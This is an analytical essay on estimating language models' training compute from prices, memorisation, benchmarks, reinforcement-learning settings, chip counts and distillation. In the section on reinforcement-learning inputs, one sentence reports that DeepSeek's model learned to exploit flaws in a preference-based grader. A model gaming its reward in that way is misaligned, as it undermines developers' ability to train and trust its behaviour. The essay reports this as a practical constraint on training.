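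Developers often use far more data than the rule of 20 predicts. A smaller model costs less to serve, so a company with many users can save money by training a small model on extra data, a practice called overtraining. The table shows how inaccurate the rule would have been for Meta's Llama 3 models, even with their exact sizes known.

| Model size | Actual tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule of 20 | Actual compute | Underestimated by a factor of |
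|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | about 1,900 | 7.7e21 | 7.2e23 | 94 |
| 70 billion | about 210 | 5.9e23 | 6.3e24 | 11 |
| 405 billion | 39 | 2.0e25 | 3.8e25 | 1.9 |

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter works tolerably well for the largest model and very badly for the smallest. An estimator who suspects overtraining can use a higher ratio, but can't tell from the model's price and speed which ratio to use. For a dense model with 200 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter gives about 5e24 FLOP, while the ratio for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gives about 5e25.

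Errors in size also lead to larger errors in compute. If the estimator assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, doubling the size estimate also doubles the data estimate, so the compute estimate quadruples. Erdil's factor of 2 in size therefore becomes a factor of 4 in compute, before counting any uncertainty about the data.

GPT-4.5 shows how uncertain it is to infer compute from price. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI priced it at 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. If price rose in proportion to size, and GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, GPT-4.5 would have 3 to 6 trillion. If all of them were active and the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training would have taken between 1.1e27 and 4.3e27 FLOP, far above the estimate from its chips. But if GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of its parameters active, and was trained on 20 tokens per active parameter,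 the range falls by a factor of 16, to between 7e25 and 2.7e26. By choosing how many parameters are active, an estimator could match almost any figure from another method. In December 2026 the online commentator Vladimir Nesov had to revise the number format, utilisation and tokens per parameter in an estimate for Claude Opus, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

Two newer methods test what a model has memorised instead of relying on prices. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, reasoning that a model cannot work out such facts and has to store them in its parameters. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. The 90% range for a new model's size is still a factor of 3.2 in either direction. If data grows in proportion to size, that becomes a factor of about 10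 in compute. Models that often decline to answer also look smaller than they are. Li's estimates fall from 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it supplies the next word in passages from famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. When Nikolić left each of 19 dense models out of the calibration in turn, the estimate for that model was always within a factor of 2 of its true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a minimum size, which ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size in tests on 16 models.

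For GPT-4.1, Li's method gives an estimate of about 2.2 trillion parameters, while Nikolić's gives a minimum of 111 billion. They can both be correct, but a minimum that low barely narrows Li's range. Li's method also tracks total parameters better than active ones, and the compute formula needs the active ones. The difference can be large: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, about 23 times fewer.

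### Benchmark scores

Models with more training compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI collects scores for models of known compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then uses each curve to estimate a closed model's compute from its score, and takes the median of these estimates.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute was known and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. These results are respectable given how little information the method requires. But the test covered only a handful of models, all with published details, and secretive developers may train their models differently.

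For GPT-4.5, the method gives 6.4e25 FLOP, well below the range of 1.3e26 to 4.0e26 FLOP estimated from its chips. The two estimates are still consistent if the method can be off by a factor of 5. The largest model in the checks used 3.8e25 FLOP, so Epoch AI had to extend the curves beyond the compute levels at which it had tested them. The curves also flatten near the top, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

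Recently published loss figures suggest that benchmark scores understate how much pretraining went into GPT-4.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. Lower loss is better, and GPT-4.5's was about 0.876, compared with 0.902 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. But GPT-4.5 scored 137 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that benchmark scores depend on reinforcement learning and pretraining loss doesn't.

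Loss can't simply replace benchmarks as a measure of compute, because better data and algorithms lower it too. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can't calibrate OpenAI's figures against another developer's. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute could explain some of that, but so could better methods. Costa similarly argues that a smooth line through compute and test results doesn't show whether compute, algorithms or data produced the gains.

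Algorithmic progress is the main reason benchmark estimates go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of 3 each year, with a range of 2 to 6. Comparing a new model with models a year older would therefore overstate its compute by about a factor of 3. Scores on some tests rise especially fast. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month among models of the same size.

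Epoch AI restricted its comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others, and it doesn't use it for reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning training can achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, which helps explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though it probably used less training compute.

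Progress makes price-based estimates of compute too low, while it makes benchmark-based estimates too high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 5 to 10 times a year. Part of such a fall can come from cheaper chips and better serving software, so a new model may look too small when its price is compared with those of older models. Overtraining can cause both methods to underestimate compute. It produces a small, cheap model that used a great deal of training compute, and it usually raises test scores less than the same compute would have in a larger model.

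### Why agreement between these methods is weak evidence

For Llama 3.1 405B, outsiders could compare two calculations that used different published facts. But estimates for closed models often share more inputs than they appear to. The chip-based and spending-based methods both end by multiplying chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. If a developer trained in an 8-bit format and outsiders assumed a 16-bit one, both results would be too low by a factor of two and would still agree.

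Sometimes one estimate is calculated from another. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 by multiplying the chip-hours used to train it by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Dividing that cost by the same price would return the original chip-hours, and so the same compute estimate. Epoch AI similarly warns researchers studying how benchmark scores depend on compute to leave out compute figures that were estimated from benchmark scores.

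Other estimates depend on the estimate for GPT-4, which is itself uncertain, so an error in it would affect them all. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 comes from secondhand reporting. When Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, Epoch started with 40% of that figure. For Claude Opus 4, it started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought was similar to GPT-4, and assumed that Anthropic had scaled up from there.

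For GPT-4.5, an estimate based on the model's name is close to the chip-based one, but this agreement is weak evidence. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes that each whole step in OpenAI's numbering represents 100 times as much compute, so a half step would be ten times. Ten times the GPT-4 estimate is 2.1e26 FLOP, and the middle of the chip-based range is 2.3e26. However, the numbering reflects what OpenAI was aiming for more than what it measured, and the GPT-4 estimate could itself be far off. Comparing the chip-based estimate with the one based on benchmark scores is a better test because the two depend on different facts, and they differ by a factor of 3.6.

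## Why is reinforcement learning compute so hard to estimate?

Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. An outside estimate that ignored post-training therefore missed about 1% of the total. That began to change around September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models and developers started to put much more compute into reinforcement learning (RL).

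The usual formula doesn't apply to RL because there is no fixed dataset to count. The model generates its own training text during RL, and the amount depends on settings that few developers publish.

### What an RL step costs

In each reinforcement learning step, the model attempts a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its first widely used reasoning model, describes this in unusual detail. The model makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each question. A program checks maths attempts by comparing the final answer with the correct one, and coding attempts by running the code against a set of tests.

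The software then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. Each right attempt then has a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the model more likely to write the right attempts and less likely to write the wrong ones, and the next step starts from the updated model.

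Generating a token takes one forward pass, which costs about 2 operations per parameter. Training on that token costs about 6, as in pretraining. This gives:

RL compute ≈ (2 × parameters × tokens generated) + (6 × parameters × tokens trained on)

If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, the total is 8 operations per parameter per token. As in pretraining, only active parameters count. Each additional round of training on the same rollouts adds 6 operations per parameter per token, because the model doesn't have to generate them again.

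The formula is closer to a minimum than a full count. DeepSeek's method adds a forward pass by also running each rollout through an earlier copy of the model, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. An older method called PPO trains a second model to predict the scores. DeepSeek notes that this second model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it could add roughly another 6 operations per parameter. An outsider who doesn't know which method a developer used can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two, even with the right token count.

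### How the DeepSeek-R1 estimate held up

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The company built it from DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3e24 FLOP of pretraining compute. DeepSeek first used RL to train an experimental reasoning model, R1-Zero, from the V3 base model, and then trained R1 from the same base in several stages.

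The original R1 paper left out the number of questions per step and attempts per question. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* filled the gap with settings from DeepSeek's earlier work: 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at each. It inferred about 8,000 steps and an average length of 4,000 tokens from the paper's charts. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 2 trillion tokens, so the estimate for R1-Zero's RL was:

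8 × 37e9 parameters × 2e12 tokens ≈ 6e23 FLOP

That is nearly 20% of the compute for pretraining V3.

Epoch AI reached the 8 slightly differently. It calculated that DeepSeek's attention mechanism doubles the compute needed for generation at this length, from 2 to 4 operations per parameter, and then added 4 for the backward pass. It didn't count a separate forward pass for the update, which would have raised the total to 10, or 25% more. That difference was very small compared with the error in the number of rollouts.

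DeepSeek has since published the missing settings in a revised version of its paper, and the chip-hours in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The table compares these figures for R1-Zero with what Epoch AI had assumed.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
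| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total attempts | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Chip-hours (H800) | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

R1-Zero's training involved about a hundredth as many attempts as Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch had called the batch size its biggest source of uncertainty, but the example it gave of a plausible error was a factor of two.

The chip-hours alone show that the estimate of 6e23 FLOP was too high. Running at full 16-bit speed, H800s could have performed at most 3.6e23 FLOP in 101,000 chip-hours. In an 8-bit format, reaching 6e23 would have required between 83% and 109% of peak speed, depending on the version of the chip, and no large training run comes close to that.

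A better estimate needs the average response length, which the charts show only roughly. Epoch AI's figure of 4,000 tokens may be too low for the full run, because responses became much longer after DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. With an average of 4,000 to 10,000 tokens, the formula gives between 6e21 and 1.6e22 FLOP. Even if every response had reached the limit, the total would be only about 6e22 FLOP, a tenth of the original estimate.

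Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for R1-Zero's RL was probably 40 to 100 times too high, a larger error than the factor of 30 it allows for its "Speculative" grade. Its cost estimate of about $1 million was only about five times too high, since the GPU-hours DeepSeek used cost $202,000 at the same price of $2 each. The cost estimate was closer because two errors partly cancelled. Epoch AI assumed far too many rollouts, but it also assumed that the chips would be as efficient in RL as in pretraining, when they were much less efficient.

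All of R1's post-training took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Besides R1-Zero, this covers 5,000 hours for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1 itself. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million more.

The disclosure also shows that RL's share depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or compute. R1-Zero's RL took almost 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining, but only around 0.2% to 0.5% as much compute. Because RL used so little compute, adding a hugely overestimated 6e23 FLOP for it to V3's pretraining makes the total only about 18% too high. The same proportional error would make the total far too high for a model that had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

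### The inputs that outsiders can't see

The R1 estimate depended on the number of attempts per question, and the range of plausible values for other models is just as wide. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reports that developers use anything from a few attempts per question to hundreds. Developers usually keep the number of questions and the number of steps secret too, and the estimator has to multiply all three. If each were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 27.

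The length of a model's answers is hard to guess because it changes during training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer answers as it improved, without being told to. An outsider can measure the length of the released model's answers, but this will overestimate the average over the run if the early answers were much shorter. It could also be an underestimate if the developer later trained the model to be more concise.

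Some rollouts are never used to update the model. If all 16 attempts at a question are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the group provides no signal about which attempts were better. A developer can discard such groups, but generating them still took compute. The compute per trained token rises from 8 operations per parameter to 10 if the developer discards half of all tokens, and to 26 if it discards nine in ten. In the latter case, someone who knew only the number of trained tokens would underestimate the compute by a factor of more than 3.

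The compute needed for scoring varies widely. Checking a maths answer takes almost none. For open-ended requests, though, DeepSeek used reward models, which grade answers, and the one for helpfulness had the same architecture as R1. A grader of that size needs a forward pass over each answer, and more compute if it reasons before grading. (Whether to count this compute in the model's total is a separate question.) DeepSeek used preference-based grading only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because with more steps the model learned to exploit the grader's flaws. Its grading compute was therefore probably modest. A developer that has found a way to prevent this exploitation could use such grading for longer, so outsiders can't assume that its grading compute was modest too.

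Even a published count of chip-hours leaves a wide range of compute estimates, because utilisation in RL is low and poorly known. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time reading parameters from memory instead of doing arithmetic. They may also wait for the longest attempts to finish.

Waiting for long attempts to finish can matter a lot, judging by R1-Zero's figures. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches and updated the model on each batch. The 198-hour run had time for about 650 such rounds, at 18 minutes each. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, an attempt that reached the length limit would have taken 11 minutes, or 22 after DeepSeek doubled the limit. DeepSeek predicted several tokens at once to shorten these waits, so the real times were probably lower, but a few very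 long attempts could still have left many chips underused.

Denain and Wu (2026) needed a figure for RL utilisation to estimate the training costs of two Chinese companies. The text of their Epoch AI article, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, gives a range of 0.05 to 0.20, but its appendix gives 0.01 to 0.10, and they don't explain the difference. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are 0.10 and about 0.03, so the choice between them changes a compute estimate by a factor of about 3. For pretraining and fine-tuning, they used 0.15 to 0.35.

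The R1-Zero run supports the lower range. Its estimated 6e21 to 1.6e22 FLOP over 101,000 H800 hours is roughly 2% to 4% of the chip's 16-bit peak. In early 2025, Epoch AI had judged a utilisation of around 5% unrealistic. But R1-Zero is only one run, from a time when large-scale RL was new, and developers have had strong reasons to improve their software since.

### Why good scores don't reveal how much RL a model had

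The amount of RL used to train a reasoning model can't be judged from its test results, as two models with published training details show.

NVIDIA built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Llama 3.1 405B and reported using 140,000 H100-hours for RL. Epoch AI converted this to about 1e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the base model's pretraining compute. Microsoft used far less RL compute for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. Its RL ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI guessed, the total was 460 million tokens and about 4e19 FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining compute.

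By these estimates, NVIDIA used a few thousand times as much RL compute as Microsoft. Yet both companies' models scored well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra's scores were comparable to those of R1 and o1.

The estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra is probably too high because Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, which is normal for pretraining, though it warned that RL might differ. With Denain and Wu's ranges, the same chip-hours give between 5e21 and 1e23 FLOP. DeepSeek and NVIDIA used almost the same number of chip-hours, 147,000 and 140,000, on chips with the same peak speed, but before DeepSeek's disclosure, R1 seemed to have had several times as much RL as NVIDIA's model.

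Phi-4-reasoning needed so little RL because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on worked examples of good reasoning, many of which came from another model. NVIDIA did this too. A model can learn a lot from such examples with little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, two passes over them took less than 3e21 FLOP.

Reasoning models can also score higher by thinking for longer when they answer a question, which requires no extra training. Epoch AI gives this as its reason for not inferring o1's training compute from its scores. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* finds from OpenAI's published charts that a developer typically has to increase RL compute 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute per answer. Two models with equal scores could therefore have had very different amounts of RL if one thinks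 longer.

### From o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI hasn't published the RL compute of any of its reasoning models. The best clue to its growth is a chart from OpenAI's o3 release livestream in April 2025. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, and shows the final version of o3 with ten times as much compute as o1.

OpenAI's presenters didn't explain what the horizontal axis of their chart measured. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart was plotted at about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still answered about 25% of the AIME questions correctly. A model with that little compute in total, including pretraining, would have done very badly. This argument seems convincing, but the chart still shows only that o3's RL used ten times as much compute as o1's. That could mean 1e24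 FLOP for o3 and 1e23 for o1, or 1e25 and 1e24.

To estimate what OpenAI spent on training in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that RL for each o-series model, from o1-preview to the first version of o3, took between 1% and 30% of its base model's compute. It presumed the base models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and estimated GPT-4o's training compute at between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP. Combining these two ranges, with their errors treated as independent, gives roughly 2e23 to 8e24 FLOP for the RL of a model built on GPT-4o. The upper end is about 40 times the lower end.

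The tenfold increase narrows the range a little, provided that the first version of o3 had about as much RL as the final one. If o1 and o3 also had the same base model and o3 was at the top of the range, 30%, then o1 was at about 3%. That would fit Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which attributes o1's gains over GPT-4o to a better training method rather than to much more training compute.

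In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every developer was still spending little on RL, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Amodei knew Anthropic's own figures but was presumably guessing about the others. Epoch AI calculated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 1e26 FLOP if hardware utilisation matched that of DeepSeek's pretraining. Utilisation is lower in RL, so the same money would buy several times less compute.

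RL compute can't keep growing for long at the rate it did from o1 to o3. At ten times every four months, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so once RL made up a large part of the total, its growth would have to slow to about that rate. In 2025 Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year. Ord reached a similar conclusion from the poor returns to RL, arguing that it could grow so fast only because it had started from a very low base.

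Errors in estimating RL compute matter more when RL is a larger share of training. If RL uses 5% as much compute as pretraining, a threefold error in either direction changes the estimated total by at most about 10%. If RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same error can double the total or cut it by a third.

Estimates of the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, differ by roughly a factor of ten. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that some observers thought xAI might have completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, while other estimates were closer to 1e26. Transformer considered the higher figure dubious. In a note to its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million.

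That cost isn't enough to estimate the compute, because outsiders would also need to know how much of the money xAI spent on RL. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, $500 million buys about 3e26 FLOP. If half of the hours had gone to RL at 10% utilisation, the total would fall to 2e26.

For the same reason, a claim that a developer used as much compute for RL as for pretraining would be ambiguous. If it meant equal chip-hours, RL would have used only about 14% to 44% as many operations as pretraining, based on the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges.

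### Did GPT-5 use less compute than GPT-4.5?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier whole-number versions of GPT had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI published neither figure, so Epoch AI reasoned mainly from OpenAI's incentives.

Epoch AI illustrates the returns to RL with round numbers. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance with only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

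This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, RL at that scale needed experiments, good training tasks and time, and OpenAI was short of all three. Each experiment takes more compute on a larger model, because the model has to generate the rollouts. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

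Hardware was another limit on GPT-5's training compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. At 35% utilisation in an 8-bit format, 200,000 H100s would take about 84 days to complete such a run. OpenAI also needed its chips for experiments and serving customers. This limited supply is a good reason to think that GPT-5 didn't use 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

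Whether GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on how much RL it had. Suppose GPT-5's pretraining took 5e25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o. To reach 1.3e26 FLOP, the low end of the chip-based estimate for GPT-4.5, RL would have needed another 8e25 FLOP, or 1.6 times the pretraining compute. On 100,000 H100s, that would have taken about three months at 10% utilisation or ten months at 3%. OpenAI probably had enough chips to do it at 10%. Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 took less compute therefore depends less on hardware limits than on its view that OpenAI lacked the tasks and experience to use that much RL well.

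Epoch AI's conclusion also depends on the estimate for GPT-4.5. If the estimate based on benchmark scores, 6.4e25 FLOP, were correct, a moderate amount of RL could have pushed GPT-5's training compute above GPT-4.5's. The chip-based estimate is better supported, so Epoch AI is probably right, but "very likely" seems a little strong for a comparison between two unpublished numbers.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6

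In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that RL compute would soon be too large to keep growing at its recent pace on a small model, and that OpenAI would have far more chips, including those at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. It said the forecast could be wrong if good pretraining data or RL tasks were scarce. Josh You separately estimated that no new pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

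OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company said that it was OpenAI's largest-ever training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at Stargate in Texas, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H100. (Both remarks appear in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, which mistakenly describes the chips as server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs.)

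If "largest-ever" refers to compute, Epoch AI's forecast was correct. OpenAI could have meant the number of chips, but a run on more and faster chips would probably have used more compute too, unless it was short or spent most of its time on RL.

None of these statements includes a FLOP total, the length of the run or the share of compute used for RL. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

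The compute estimate depends heavily on the unknown share of time spent on RL. If OpenAI ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s, pretraining alone at 35% utilisation would total about 6.8e26 FLOP. RL alone would total 1.9e26 at 10% utilisation and 6e25 at 3%. An even split of the time, with RL at 10%, would give 4.4e26. An 8-bit format could double any of these totals, so the same chip count is compatible with a run of more than 1e27 FLOP and with one smaller than GPT-4.5's.

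According to Fried, OpenAI also said that Astra was the first model it trained with significant supervision from other models. Those models needed their own compute, and the chip count doesn't show whether OpenAI included it.

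## Whose compute counts when a model learns from another model?

GPT-6 Astra, like many models, learned from other models. Developers often train a new model partly on the output of an existing one, so some of the compute behind the new model's abilities was used in a different training run. Analysts have no agreed way to account for that compute, so two who agree on every fact about a model can report totals that differ by a factor of 20.

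### How one model teaches another

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Those outputs can be the probabilities the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. After the words "She poured the tea into the", the teacher might give 60% to "cup", 25% to "mug" and tiny shares to thousands of other tokens. The developer trains the student to match all of these probabilities, which carry more information than the single correct token used in ordinary pretraining.

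The savings can be large. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI adds that a full account would also include the compute used to train the teacher and run it to produce the probabilities.

Producing the teacher's probabilities often takes more compute than training the student on them. For each token, the teacher's forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter and the student's training takes 6, so the teacher uses more compute if it has more than three times as many parameters as the student.

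A teacher can also write text for the student to train on, which developers call synthetic data. The student learns from this text as it would from any other. This works even when the developer can reach the teacher only through a paid service. The developer can also store the text, filter it and reuse it for later models.

Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, relied heavily on synthetic data, which Epoch AI says OpenAI's GPT-4o generated. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

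A rough calculation shows how generating data for a model as small as phi-4 could take so much compute. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated, it uses about 4e11 operations to write each token. Training phi-4 on that token once takes 8.4e10, about a fifth as much. At that rate, compute equal to a quarter of phi-4's pretraining would produce only one new token for every 19 that phi-4 processed. Epoch AI's 25% figure could fit if Microsoft used the same synthetic text several times, or if GPT-4o is smaller than Erdil estimated. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so the 25% is uncertain too.

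Leaving out the synthetic data makes phi-4's total too low by a fifth if the 25% comes on top of the budget, or by a quarter if the budget already includes it. That error is small for an outside estimate. Leaving out the compute used to train a teacher model can cause a much larger error.

### Llama 4 Maverick and its teacher

The best-documented teacher of this kind is Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) also previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth uses 288 billion of its nearly 2 trillion parameters for each token.

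Meta "codistilled" Maverick from Behemoth, so Maverick learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was itself being pretrained. Pretraining Behemoth already required a forward pass over each training token, and Meta could use the resulting probabilities to train Maverick with little extra compute. This covered most of Maverick's training data. For data that Behemoth had not trained on, Meta ran separate forward passes. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of Meta's disclosures, reports that Meta trained Maverick on both Behemoth's probabilities and the actual next token, and changed the weight given to each during training.

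Meta reported a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens but didn't break the number down by model. If both models trained on 30 trillion, the short formula gives:

Behemoth: 6 × 288e9 × 30e12 ≈ 5.2e25 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × 17e9 × 30e12 ≈ 3.1e24 FLOP

The forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* also puts Behemoth at about 5e25 FLOP. Meta's hardware figures make this plausible. Meta trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs that each achieved 390 trillion FLOP/s, and at that rate a run of 5.2e25 FLOP takes about 48 days. The estimate leaves out Behemoth's post-training, which included large-scale RL. It could also exceed the compute Meta had used on Behemoth when it released Maverick.

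By these figures, the teacher, Behemoth, took 17 times as much compute as the student, Maverick. Maverick's total is 3.1e24 FLOP if only its own training counts and 5.5e25 FLOP if all of Behemoth's pretraining counts too.

Codistillation also saved a lot of compute. If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then run it over 30 trillion tokens to produce probabilities for Maverick to learn from, those forward passes alone would have taken about 1.7e25 FLOP, more than five times the compute used to train Maverick.

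Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a page of notes on the model family, that Meta abandoned it because it performed poorly, although Meta had claimed it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

### Why an unreleased teacher is invisible from outside

Outsiders know about Behemoth only because Meta announced it. Without the announcement, someone could still have made a sound estimate of Maverick's own training compute, 3.1e24 FLOP, from the downloaded model's active parameters and the token count. But they would not have known about a training run 17 times larger.

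The usual clues about closed models don't help outsiders estimate the training compute of an unreleased teacher model. It has no price or public benchmark scores, and nobody outside the developer can time its answers or test which facts it has memorised. Satellite images can't show which models a developer trained at a site.

Developers have good reasons to keep a teacher model private. Each token from Behemoth takes about 17 times as much arithmetic as one from Maverick, so serving it to the public would be expensive. Epoch AI describes distillation as increasingly standard practice among frontier developers. If so, developers may have many teacher models they haven't announced.

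A model that learns from another model can seem to need little training compute if the teacher's compute is left out. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters that scores 94% on the 2026 AIME competition. The paper gives the model's training compute as 1.71e21 FLOP, one to three orders of magnitude below that of models with similar scores.

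That total, 1.71e21 FLOP, covers Limite's pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning, but not its RL. Prignano and colleagues calculated it from Limite's own parameters and tokens, so it also leaves out the compute used by the models that produced its training data. Limite's post-training began with distillation from millions of filtered solutions, and it scored about 82% after this stage, before any RL. Synthetic documents and rewritten web pages also made up about a third of the pretraining mixture, not counting synthetic problems and solutions. Part of Limite's efficiency does come from specialising in mathematics (when asked what photosynthesis is, it began to describe cells dividing), but the total measures only the compute needed to train Limite once the teachers' outputs existed.

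Distillation therefore makes outside estimation methods give different results. Estimates based on a student's price and speed are low because these reflect its own small size, while estimates based on its benchmark scores are higher because the scores reflect what it learned from the teacher. The higher figure isn't an estimate of the teacher's compute either, because the student picks up only part of the teacher's ability.

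The effect is hard to isolate in Maverick's case. Meta said Maverick's results on reasoning and coding were comparable to those of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3e24 FLOP to pretrain, almost the same as Maverick. By that comparison, Maverick doesn't seem to have needed unusually little compute for its performance. Meta also said that Maverick beat GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, but GPT-4o was nearly a year older, and better training methods could explain much of the difference.

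*Distillation Scaling Laws* found that distillation beats ordinary training, up to a certain amount of compute, if the teacher already exists or will serve many students. If the developer needs only one student and has to train the teacher first, ordinary training is generally better. So a developer that trains a large teacher probably plans to train several students from it or use it in other ways, which complicates assigning the teacher's compute to one model.

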